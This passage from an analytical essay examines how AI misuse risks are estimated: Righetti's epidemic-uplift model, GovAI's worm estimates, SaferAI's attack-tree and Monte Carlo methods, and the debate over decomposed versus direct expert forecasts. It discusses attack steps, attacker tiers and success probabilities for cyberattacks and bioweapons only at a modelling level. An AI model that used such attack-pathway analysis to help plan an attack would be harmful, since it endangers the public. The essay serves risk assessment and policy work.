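The trial measures only the graduates, so Righetti estimates the effect on biologists with doctorates and on people without a relevant degree. He then removes those the authorities would catch or stop, estimates how many of the rest would try each year, and multiplies that number by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The attempts per year in the table are his yearly epidemic risk divided by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.

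| | At present | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Expected attempts per year by such people | 0.0075 (one in about 130 years) | 0.05 (one in about 19 years) |
| Chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

With AI, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the share of them who would try in a given year falls from about one in 12 million to about one in 19 million. The share falls because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates are much more likely than the others to try.

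He also assumes that AI doubles the share of people in the other two groups who would try an attack. If that share stayed the same, the yearly risk with AI would be roughly 0.6% rather than 1%. No laboratory trial could measure this part of the increase, because testing whether volunteers can complete a harmless task doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack.

Righetti estimates a wide range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, from 0.15% to 13%. The bottom of that range equals the central estimate for the present. If an epidemic occurs, he expects about 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His expected deaths per year come from simulations that draw from all the ranges, so they don't equal the product of the central figures.

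The central estimates imply about 12,000 additional deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death. He concludes that AI at this level would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their medians rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. At the same value per death, that increase is worth about $50 billion, half the threshold Righetti used.

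That comparison depends on an interpretation of OpenAI's definition. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. These figures describe the size of a disaster, while Righetti's $100 billion is a yearly average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions die. By size alone, the epidemic is far above OpenAI's level even at the bottom of Righetti's range, with or without AI. AI changes the epidemic's probability, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what yearly probability is too high.

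### Harm figures in law

California's SB 53 sets much lower figures, at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing risks of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written one in addition to their voluntary policies, so a company can use two definitions of a catastrophe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its voluntary policy and leaves the legal definition to its SB 53 framework.

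Past worms show how far apart these figures are. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry would roughly reach the Californian figure, and NotPetya would be about ten times as high but remain far below OpenAI's. Worst-case versions of either worm could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry spread for only seven hours before someone triggered a kill switch in its code.

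If AI met the 25% threshold for lone hackers, Halstead and Righetti's risk model implies that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. That range is above California's harm figures and well below OpenAI's, but a yearly average is the wrong number to compare with the Californian figures, because they also describe the size of a disaster rather than a yearly limit. An analyst would need the chance that a worm causes more than $1 billion in damage within the year. Someone would also have to decide what chance is acceptable, which Halstead and Righetti leave to others.

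The table shows how far each quantity goes towards testing a threshold.

| Quantity | What it says about a tier | Thresholds it can help test | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the tier's attackers are to succeed | Harm thresholds, and claims that attackers become "more likely" to succeed | A cut-off for "can do it"; for harm, the number of attacks and the damage from each |
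| Ability share | How many people or groups could do it | Help for novices, such as 10% more science graduates | The size of the tier, the share who would try, and the remaining steps |
| Time | Whether the tier could finish within its limit | Faster or more numerous attacks, such as OpenAI's High cyber threshold | The number of staff, and how many more attacks the saved time allows |
| Cost | Which tiers can't afford the step | Cheaper attacks, such as METR's comparison with hiring experts | The skills available, the cost of failures, and the money needed for other steps |
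| Failed attempts | Whether the tier can afford enough tries | AI that works alone, such as OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | The cost of each try, the risk of discovery, and how many targets count as "many" |
| Skill | Whether the tier's staff include the right people | AI that replaces specialists, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | The share of such people who would succeed, and the AI they already have |

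## Combining step estimates into an estimate for the whole attack

To compare a risk with a harm threshold, an analyst needs to know how often whole attacks succeed, but a panel usually estimates one step at a time. Each quantity the panel estimates, such as probability or time, has its own rule for combining the steps.

| Quantity | Steps that the attacker must all complete | Alternative routes to the same goal |
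|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiply the chances, each given success at all earlier steps | If the attacker can try every route, 1 minus the chance that all of them fail; otherwise, the chance for the chosen route |
| Time | Add if the steps follow one another; take the longest if attackers work on them at once | Time on the successful route, plus time lost on others |
| Cost | Add, counting shared purchases once | Cost of the successful route, plus money lost on others |
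| Failed attempts | Add, if a failure only means repeating the same step | Failures on every route the attacker tries |
| Skill | Take the hardest step | Take the route whose hardest step is easiest |

The arithmetic is simple, but it goes wrong easily, because experts estimate each step as if it stood alone.

### One year for three steps

Suppose an attack has three steps that must be done in order, and a panel gives the attacker a 50% chance of completing each within 12 months. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. An analyst who reports this as the chance of a successful attack within a year has allowed the attacker 12 months for each step, or three years in total.

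With 12 months in all, the chance is much lower. If each step has the same constant rate of success λ, the chance of completing all three by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt + (λt)²/2)

If an attack has three steps that must be done in sequence, and each has a 50% chance of being completed within 12 months of starting, the chance of completing the whole attack within 12 months is 3.3%. This assumes that the steps' durations are independent and that each step has the same constant completion rate λ, so λt is 0.69 at month 12. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%, which is almost four times too high because it allows 12 months for each step instead of 12 months for the whole attack.

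The product is also wrong for a three-year attack. An attacker who finishes the first step in two months can use the ten months saved for the later steps, and the formula gives a 34% chance of success within 36 months. Multiplying the three estimates ignores this saved time and gives 12.5%, which by the same formula is the chance of success within about 21 months, a period the panel was not asked about. The 12.5% would be correct for 12 months only if the attacker could start all three steps at once with a full team on each, which takes three times as many people.

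Dividing the time equally among the steps doesn't solve the problem. If the panel estimates the chance of completing each step within four months, a constant rate implies 21% per step and a product of 0.9%. This is too low, again because the calculation doesn't let an attacker who finishes one step early use the time saved on the next. A safer method is to ask for several points on each step's curve, then have a computer simulate many attacks and add up the step times in each. An analyst with only the three 50% estimates should at least describe the result as "12.5%, with up to 12 months for each step".

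The same mistake overstates the risk of an attack but understates the factor by which AI multiplies that risk. If AI doubles the rate of success at every step and each step is allowed 12 months, the chance per step rises from 50% to 75%, and the product of these chances rises from 12.5% to 42%, a factor of 3.4. If the whole attack is allowed only 12 months, its chance of success rises from 3.3% to 16%, a factor of 4.9.

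### Attackers who are good at every step

Attackers also differ in skill, and those who do well at one step will often do well at the next. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of success at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the strong attackers complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and the weak ones 0.1% of the time. Overall, 36.5% of attacks succeed, almost three times the 12.5% obtained by multiplying the averages.

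The multiplication rule still works if experts estimate the chance at each step only for attackers who completed the earlier steps. Nine in ten of the attackers who complete the first step are strong, so the chance at the second step is 82%. At the third it is 89%, so the chance of completing all three steps is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%. An expert who answers 50% for the second step has estimated the chance for attackers in general instead of for those who completed the first step.

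Differences between targets have the same effect. A company that is careless about security is probably easier to break into and easier to move around in afterwards.

The shared budget makes the 12.5% too high, and the differences between attackers make it too low. The table shows both effects, assuming each attacker has a constant success rate.

| Chance at each step within 12 months | Overall, with 12 months for each step | Overall, with 12 months in all |
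|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 70% for half, 30% for half | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| 90% for half, 10% for half | 36.5% | 20% |

For a one-year attack, the product of the averages is too high in the top two rows and too low in the bottom row. An analyst who doesn't know how much attackers differ can't tell whether the product is too high or too low.

Comparing the results with and without AI doesn't remove the error. If AI raises the weak attackers from 10% to 50% at every step and doesn't help the strong ones, the average chance per step rises from 50% to 70%, and the product almost triples, from 12.5% to 34%. But the true chance, with 12 months for each step, rises only from 36.5% to 43%, because the strong attackers already accounted for nearly all the successes.

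A panel could avoid this by estimating every step twice, once for a strong group in the tier and once for a weak one. The analyst would calculate the whole pathway for each group before averaging the two results. This doubles the number of questions, so it may be worth doing only for tiers whose members differ a lot.

### Two years of effort in GovAI's worm estimates

Both problems seem to affect a published estimate. In the second wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti allowed 12 months for developing an exploit like EternalBlue and another 12 for the rest of the work on a worm. They then combined the probabilities of success at these two steps into an "end-to-end capability", which their risk model applies to a single year. The estimate of one year's risk therefore appears to allow the attacker two years of work.

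The table shows how much this could matter for a criminal group at the OC3 level. The last two columns are alternatives to the product. One allows 12 months in total for both tasks, done one after the other at constant rates. The other allows 12 months for each task but assumes that every group able to develop the exploit could also do the rest.

| Source of the estimates | Exploit | Rest of the work | Product | 12 months for both | Every capable group can do the rest |
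|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 6% | 33% | 2% | 1.1% | 6% |
| Median security expert | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 1% |
| Median superforecaster | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 7% | 25% |

The double budget roughly doubles the result only if the tasks have to be done one after another. They didn't have to be in 2017, since Russian hackers had started work on NotPetya in December 2016, about four months before the exploits became public. Some members of a group of ten could likewise write the rest of the worm while others look for a flaw, although fewer than ten people would then be working on each task. For mid-tier states (OC4), the error is small either way, because Halstead and Righetti are almost certain that such states could do the rest. If one month of work remained once the exploit was ready, these states' chance would fall only from 33% to 31%.

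The link between the tasks could change the result more. Respondents had to estimate the rest of the work assuming that the exploit was available to the attacker, for example because someone had published it. Their answers therefore cover all OC3 groups, including the many that could not have written such an exploit. A group that had written one would probably be much better than average at the rest. Halstead and Righetti's range for the end-to-end capability of OC3 groups is 0.1–5%, which includes the 2% and the 1.1% but not the 6%.

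They assume that all attackers in a tier are equally capable, but this doesn't make the tasks independent. Learning that OC3 groups can develop such exploits would also be a reason to think they can write the rest of a worm. Halstead and Righetti similarly argue that an AI model that is good at developing these exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, because both may depend on general coding ability. The two probabilities would then rise together, and multiplying separate estimates would understate the chance that an attacker with AI can do both.

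### Adding up money, time and failures

An attack can exceed a budget that covers each of its steps. Three steps that cost $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000 each fit the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation, but together they cost $15,000. Adding the estimates can overstate the total when steps share an expense. If each of the three figures includes the same $3,000 of equipment, the attacker only has to buy it once, so the attack costs $9,000, which is within the budget.

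An attacker who reaches the last step pays the full $15,000. If each step succeeds half the time, and attackers pay for a step whether or not it works, half of them never pay for the second step and three-quarters never pay for the third, so the average attacker spends $8,000. Only one in eight succeeds, so attackers as a group spend $64,000 for every success. The $15,000 helps show which tiers could afford the attack, but a criminal group deciding whether such attacks are worth the money would care more about the $64,000.

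Average times can be added, but medians generally can't. If each of three steps has a median time of 12 months and a constant rate of completion, the median total is about 46 months, rather than the 36 months given by adding the medians, because a long delay at any one step holds up the whole attack. The average is 17.3 months per step and 51.9 months in total. The median total would be close to 36 months only if attackers' times varied little, for example if nearly everyone took 11 to 13 months per step.

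Working on all three steps at once saves less time than the rule suggests. Each team's median time is still 12 months, but the attack can't go ahead until all three teams have finished, and the median time for that is 27 months.

Adding the ends of experts' ranges is also a mistake. In this example, 80% of attackers who complete a step take between 1.8 and 40 months. Adding those figures across three steps gives a range of 5.5 to 120 months, but 80% of total times lie between 19 and 92 months, because few attackers are very lucky or very unlucky three times in a row. This narrower range assumes that delays at different steps are unrelated, and it would be wider if some attackers were slow at every step.

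The total number of failed attempts depends on where the attacker has to restart after a failure. In a three-step attack where each try at a step has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who only has to repeat the failed step fails once per step on average, or three times in total. If any failure means starting the whole attack again, only one attack in eight succeeds, and seven fail on average before one works.

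Rating the skill an attack requires by its hardest step ignores how many hard steps there are. An attack with one step that requires an expert gets the same rating as an attack with ten such steps. But if an expert has an 80% chance of completing each of these steps, independently of the others, the expert's chance of completing them all is 80% for the first attack and 11% for the second.

### Alternative routes

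Attackers often have more than one way to complete a step. In a quantified attack tree, the analyst puts an estimate at the end of each branch and works back towards the attacker's goal, using one rule where the attacker needs all the branches and another where any one is enough. SaferAI's paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses three rules. With AND, the attacker needs every method to work. With OR and CHOICE, one success is enough, but the attacker can try every method under OR and only one under CHOICE.

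Murray and colleagues give the example of a data thief who can either hide the data in ordinary network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick. After committing to one method, the thief can't use the other because of the risk of exposure.

If one method has a 30% chance of success and another has a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the AND rule gives 12% and the OR rule gives 58% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). The CHOICE rule gives 40% if the attacker picks the better method, or 35% if the attacker can't tell which is better and picks at random.

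The 58% estimate depends on two further assumptions. The attacker must have enough time and money to try both methods, which brings back the problem of the shared budget. The methods must also fail for unrelated reasons. If every target that stops the better method also stops the other one, an attacker who tries both has no more than a 40% chance of success.

Routes often share steps too. Suppose an attacker first has to get into a building, with a 50% chance, and can then use either of two methods that each work half the time. Each route has a 25% chance of working, and applying OR to the two routes gives 44%. The correct figure is 37.5%, which is the 50% chance of getting in multiplied by the 75% chance that at least one method works. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly instead of applying OR to whole routes that share a step.

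There may also be routes that no one has thought of. A "leak" term can represent them, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes had a 10% chance of working, the 58% would become 62%.

Halstead and Righetti use the OR rule to combine tiers of attacker. If one tier has a 20% chance of launching a worm in a year and another has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 44%. This calculation again assumes that the tiers are independent. If both chances depended on whether some widely used program contains the right kind of flaw, the figure could be as low as 30%.

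The cost and probability in an estimate have to come from the same route. An attacker may have one route that costs $5,000 and works 20% of the time, and another that costs $50,000 and works 70% of the time. An analyst who calculates the lowest cost and the highest probability separately will report a $5,000 attack with a 70% chance of success, although neither route has both.

SaferAI's researchers considered building an attack tree for one typical network and decided against it. A single network would not show how the effect of AI varies from one network to another, there is little data on particular network designs, and the tree might need more estimates than a panel could provide. Instead, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities with arrows showing which ones affect others. Small pieces of it still work like attack trees.

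### SaferAI's simulation

SaferAI's researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' ranges through to the final result. The simulation repeats the risk calculation many times, each time with new values drawn at random from those ranges.

The researchers first fit a distribution to each expert's answer to each question. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which can't go below 0% or above 100% and can be lopsided in either direction. For quantities such as the number of attempts they use the PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a lowest value a, a highest value b and a most likely value m. Its mean is

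(a + 4m + b)/6

In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. The spread of the results across rounds shows how uncertain the yearly damage is.

Calculating the chance for the whole attack from one expert's estimates at a time matters when some experts are more pessimistic than others about every step. If one expert gives the attacker an 80% chance at each of three steps and another gives 20%, the overall chance is 51.2% by the first expert's estimates and 0.8% by the second's, an average of 26%. Drawing each step's estimate from a randomly chosen expert would give an average of 12.5%, and many of the simulated attacks would mix 80% and 20% steps, which matches neither expert's view.

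The simulation doesn't do the same for one expert's own doubts. An expert might be torn between 80% and 20% at every step for a single reason, such as not knowing whether AI agents work well on real networks. That expert's overall estimate should also be 26%. But the simulation draws each step separately once it has picked the expert and the level of AI ability, so the average would be 12.5%.

The researchers treat a best guess as the most likely value, because studies of expert judgement have found that this is what people tend to report. When the range is lopsided, the most likely value can be far from the mean. If an expert's best guess is 200 attempts a year, with limits of 100 and 900, the mean is 300. If the same expert's best guess with AI is 220, with limits of 150 and 350, the mean is 230. The simulated risk falls even though the best guess rises, because the range is narrower.

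This seems to have happened in some of SaferAI's results. Two of its nine attack scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, showed less risk with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The estimates with AI came from simulated experts, which often predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the lopsided baseline ranges, which lowered the means further. Asking the same people for both estimates, while showing them the baseline range, might prevent some of these false decreases.

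For the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, the mean total risk with AI was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A small number of very high results raised the mean, so reporting only the median would make the risk look much lower. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year.

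### What "given that the previous step succeeded" covers

In SaferAI's model, one failure ends the attack, so this condition covers the whole attack up to that point. An expert who thinks only about the previous step will miss part of the condition.

Over three steps, an expert who considers only the previous step underestimates the overall chance of success slightly. If half of attackers have a 90% chance at each step and half have a 10% chance, this expert answers 82% for both the second and third steps, which gives an overall chance of 34% instead of 36.5%. Over ten steps, the estimate is 8% when the true figure is 17%. An expert who ignored success at earlier steps and answered 50% every time would put the ten-step chance at only 0.1%.

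Stating the AI's ability in the question also accounts for some of the connection between steps, because a more capable model tends to help with several of them, but it doesn't account for differences in the attackers' own skill. Murray and colleagues explain that an analyst can add skill to the network as a common cause of success at several steps. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can link the steps with a copula, a mathematical function that makes quantities rise and fall together without changing the distribution of any one of them. They left these methods out of their cyber example to keep it simple.

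They also don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. If AI doubled the chance of success and this attracted 50% more attackers, the number of successful attacks would triple. A panel that estimated the number of attackers without knowing about the higher chance of success could miss the extra attackers.

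### Finding the bottleneck

Since the probabilities of the steps multiply, their logarithms add, and an analyst can use this to measure how much each step contributes to an attack's difficulty. A step's share is

ln pᵢ/(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

For steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the shares are 3%, 22% and 74%. The step with a probability of 0.1 is the bottleneck, and making that step certain to succeed would raise the chance of the whole attack tenfold.

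In SaferAI's ransomware model, where the overall chance is 6.4% before counting whether the victim pays, no step stands out like this. Running the attacker's code has the largest share (25%), followed by getting into the network (19%), spreading to other machines (16%), gaining administrator rights (13%) and encrypting the data (8%). The steps SaferAI left out of the panel's questions have a combined share of 19%.

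GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* also finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in two possible routes to a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. When the difficulty is spread across many steps, testing AI on one step reveals little about how much it helps with the whole attack. An attack with ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds 2.8% of the time. An AI that makes one step certain to succeed raises this to 4%, while one that improves every step to 80% raises it to almost 11%.

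The shares depend on how the analyst divides the attack. Splitting the step with a 10% chance into five parts, each with a 63% chance, leaves the attack just as hard, but each part then has a share of only 15%. The step with a 50% chance would then appear to be the bottleneck, because its share is 22%.

SaferAI also uses logarithms, to work out how much of the uplift comes from each part of the model. It starts from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Because the model multiplies its parts together, each part's contribution is the logarithm of the factor by which AI changes it. Suppose AI leaves the step with a 0.9 chance of success unchanged, but raises the 0.5 step to 1 and the 0.1 step to 0.12. The middle step then accounts for 79% of the uplift and the hardest step for 21%. But the hardest step now accounts for 95% of the remaining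 difficulty, so a defender who looked only at the uplift might protect the wrong step.

Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, five kinds of step most influenced the uplift in the chance of success: getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading, and causing the final damage. The ransomware panel estimated an effect of AI for only these five. Steps without an estimate can't contribute to the uplift, so this result may partly reflect which steps the researchers asked about.

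Judging steps by time or cost can identify a different bottleneck. In the invented attack below, the attacker studies the target for nine months, buys expensive tools and then has to act without the victim noticing.

| Step | Probability | Share of difficulty | Time | Share of time | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target | 90% | 3% | 9 months | 75% | $20,000 | 11% |
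| Obtain the tools | 50% | 22% | 2 months | 17% | $150,000 | 86% |
| Act unnoticed | 10% | 74% | 1 month | 8% | $5,000 | 3% |

Each step is the bottleneck by one of the three measures. Murray and colleagues report that the Google DeepMind framework counts a step as a bottleneck if it needs at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Judged by cost alone, studying the target and obtaining the tools would both qualify, but acting unnoticed would not, even though nine out of ten attackers who reach that step fail at it.

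Murray and colleagues object that calculating a total cost means converting time, money and knowledge into one unit, but they say cost may give a simpler idea of uplift. In the example, an AI that did the nine months of study in a week would let the attacker try about four times as often, but ranking the steps by probability would put the study step last.

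## Asking about the outcome of the whole attack instead of its steps

An analyst can ask experts for a direct estimate of the final outcome, such as the yearly damage from ransomware or the chance of an epidemic. The experts don't calculate this estimate from parts, so the analyst doesn't need rules for combining steps. In an online exchange with Jakub Krys of SaferAI about SaferAI's method, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued that direct estimates would probably be more accurate than any calculation from step estimates.

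### Attackers who follow profit and defenders who respond

Roger would show experts what a new AI model can do and ask them for the median annual risk. His main reason is that attackers and defenders react to events. If attacks become very profitable, their number may rise sharply. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and attackers will also run out of easy targets. Experts can allow for all of this when they estimate a year's damage, but not when they estimate the chance of completing one step.

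Suppose two experts agree that AI doubles the chance of success in SaferAI's ransomware baseline, from 6.4% to 12.8% per attempt. With the same number of attempts, yearly damage rises from about $100 million to $200 million. The first expert expects the profits to attract three times as many attempts, bringing the damage to about $600 million. The second expects companies to respond after three months and push the chance back down to 6.4%, which gives about $130 million for the year. Their totals differ almost fivefold, even though they agree on how AI changes every step.

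SaferAI asks separately about the number of attempts, so the first expert could raise that figure. The second expert has no good place to record how defenders would respond. Krys agrees that the biggest drawback of such models is probably that they are static, but he isn't confident that experts would account for defenders' responses any better in their heads.

Krys prefers narrow questions because experts in SaferAI's workshops found them easier to reason about and agreed more on the answers. Roger thinks agreement is a bad reason to prefer them. He argues that if experts agree about the steps but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps produce the total, and a model chosen by the organisers hides this. Krys answers that experts who disagree about the total may be picturing different scenarios. SaferAI's pilot study gives him some support, since two experts misread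 a question about a single step, and a question about a whole year's damage leaves much more open to interpretation. But he admits he has no good counterargument if someone wants experts to use their own interpretations so that the average covers many possible scenarios.

Krys also wants to know where the risk comes from. A developer who learns only that a model adds $5 billion of damage a year doesn't know which ability to test or which safeguard to add. Roger would give experts data on narrow questions and let them explain their estimates, with explicit calculations if they like. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the experts or the organisers should combine the parts.

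Krys concedes that SaferAI hasn't compared the two methods, and that errors in combining the steps may offset any benefit of asking narrow questions. SaferAI hopes to use both in future and to calibrate its step-based models against direct estimates.

### Two kinds of estimate in the worm study

In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents both to estimate attackers' capability and willingness and to answer two direct questions about worms that destroy or encrypt data. The table gives the median answers without further AI progress and with AI that enables a quarter of lone professional hackers to develop an exploit like EternalBlue. The first two baselines are calculated from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

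| Direct question about 2026 | Respondents | Without further AI progress | With the AI in the scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| Same | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| Same | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

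In their risk model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year. The answers about total damage imply that it adds much more, $52 billion for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster.

The answers about a $10 billion worm are far closer to the model. Assuming that such a worm would cause $10 billion to $100 billion in damage, Halstead and Righetti calculate a baseline of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' answers and $0.99 billion from the superforecasters'. If AI multiplies these baselines by 3.5 and 3, it adds about $6 billion and $2 billion a year. Both baselines are also roughly in line with history, since the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya averages about $1 billion a year since 2009. But this method is only partly direct, because Halstead and Righetti, not the respondents, supplied the damage per attack.

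The baselines for total damage are about ten times the historical rate, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. Small worms probably can't explain the gap, because worms spread exponentially and the largest few should cause most of the damage.

Tiny probabilities may explain part of it. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage. The researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in that range, added the results and let respondents adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range averages $3 trillion, this answer adds $3 billion a year, three times the historical rate. An answer of 0.01% would have added only $0.3 billion, and few people can judge which is closer to the truth. Halstead and Righetti's own rough upper limit for a single worm is $150 billion.

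Another difference is that the model covers only the first major worm of the year, while the question about total damage covers every worm. Halstead and Righetti left out later worms because the first might prompt better security or inspire copycats, and they considered these effects too difficult to model. If attacks happen at a constant rate and don't affect one another, the historical 13% chance of at least one attack in a year means an average of 0.14 attacks a year, so counting later attacks adds only 7% to the expected number. Even with a 41% chance, counting them adds only 29%. The difference in coverage could explain a tenfold gap only if one major worm typically set off many others.

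The two direct questions get similar answers about how many times AI multiplies the risk, but those answers can lead to opposite decisions about a threshold in dollars. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds $10 billion of damage a year. This AI would be below that threshold according to the answers about a $10 billion worm, but far above it according to the answers about total damage.

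Direct estimates can also hide disagreements. When Halstead and Righetti ran their own estimates and the two groups' estimates through the model, the totals were usually within a factor of ten of each other, but the groups disagreed substantially about which tiers of attacker would cause the damage. This matters for choosing safeguards, because respondents thought that restrictions on a model would mainly hold back less skilled attackers.

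The study's comparison of the methods is imperfect because the same people answered both kinds of question after reading the same briefing. Their direct estimates may rest partly on their thinking about the steps.

### A survey that asked only about epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

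Each scenario needed only one number, so the institute could ask about 13 AI abilities and several safeguards. For AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert estimated a risk of 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made it harder to get around their models' refusals and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A step-based study would have needed new estimates for several steps in each scenario.

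Estimates of the overall risk don't show why it rises. An expert who raises their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% may expect more people to be capable of an attack, more people to try, or each attempt to be more likely to succeed. Righetti's model gives a similar rise, but it also shows how much of that rise depends on his assumption that AI makes people more willing to try.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that models had already done so. The institute's test showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

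This mistake makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. The question assumed that a model passed the test in early 2026. Someone who expected this after 2030 would see it as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought, and might raise their estimate for reasons unrelated to troubleshooting. The 1.5% could then reflect the risk in a world of rapid AI progress more than the effect of one ability. A step question tied to a test score has the same weakness, but gives the expert fewer other consequences of rapid progress to consider.

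### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Researchers have compared direct estimates with estimates split into parts since at least the 1970s. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly gave 151 people problems either whole or split into parts. Splitting the problems improved people's judgements, especially on problems they knew little about.

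MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when splitting an estimate into parts helps. They had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the average factor by which the estimates were wrong on five of the ten problems.

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate wrong by a factor of | Split estimate wrong by a factor of |
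|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a quantity into parts reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong expect splitting to help when the whole is hard to estimate, when people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and when their errors on the parts don't all go in the same direction. The problem about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

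The yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks is hard to estimate, but experts may not know more about the parts, such as how often a criminal group with a hypothetical AI would gain administrator rights. Their errors probably tend to go in the same direction, since someone who overrates AI is likely to overrate it at every step. If ten estimates are each 20% too high, their product is more than six times the true value. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also describes multiplied estimates as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

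Krys defends narrow questions by citing research including *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, which deals with probabilities instead of quantities. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by splitting the estimate using a related event. The split estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered again.

Splitting by a related event is usually more forgiving than multiplying a chain of steps. Suppose an expert thinks that 60% of ransomware victims have insurance, and that 50% of insured victims pay the ransom and 20% of the others do. The overall share who pay is

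0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

If both payment rates are a fifth too high, the result is also a fifth too high. The error doesn't grow as it would when multiplying ten probabilities, so the students' results only weakly support multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence about how long it will take. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the students' estimated distributions, and estimating the subtasks separately made no difference.

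*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short review on an online forum, finds hardly any evidence on whether multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research in which Lawrence and colleagues warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people. Tiredness is a plausible problem for SaferAI's experts, who gave 50 estimates each.

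The organisers' choice of structure can also determine the result. Erik Jenner, commenting on a survey that split the risk from AI into steps, pointed out that some people give probabilities near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. If someone answers 50% for each of six independent events, the overall probability is 1.6% if all six must happen and 98% if any one is enough. A respondent who directly estimates the overall probability at 20% would reject both results, so collecting direct estimates as well would at least reveal the problem.

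The forum review suggests a quick test in which four forecasters divide 70 questions among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, finishing in under six hours. They would split a random selection of the questions into parts and answer the rest directly. For cyberattacks, one group of experts could estimate the chance that an AI model completes a whole cyber range while another estimates the chance for each step. This would show which method better predicts technical success, but it would not test Roger's main argument, because nobody on a cyber range is attracted by profit or spends more on security after a loss.
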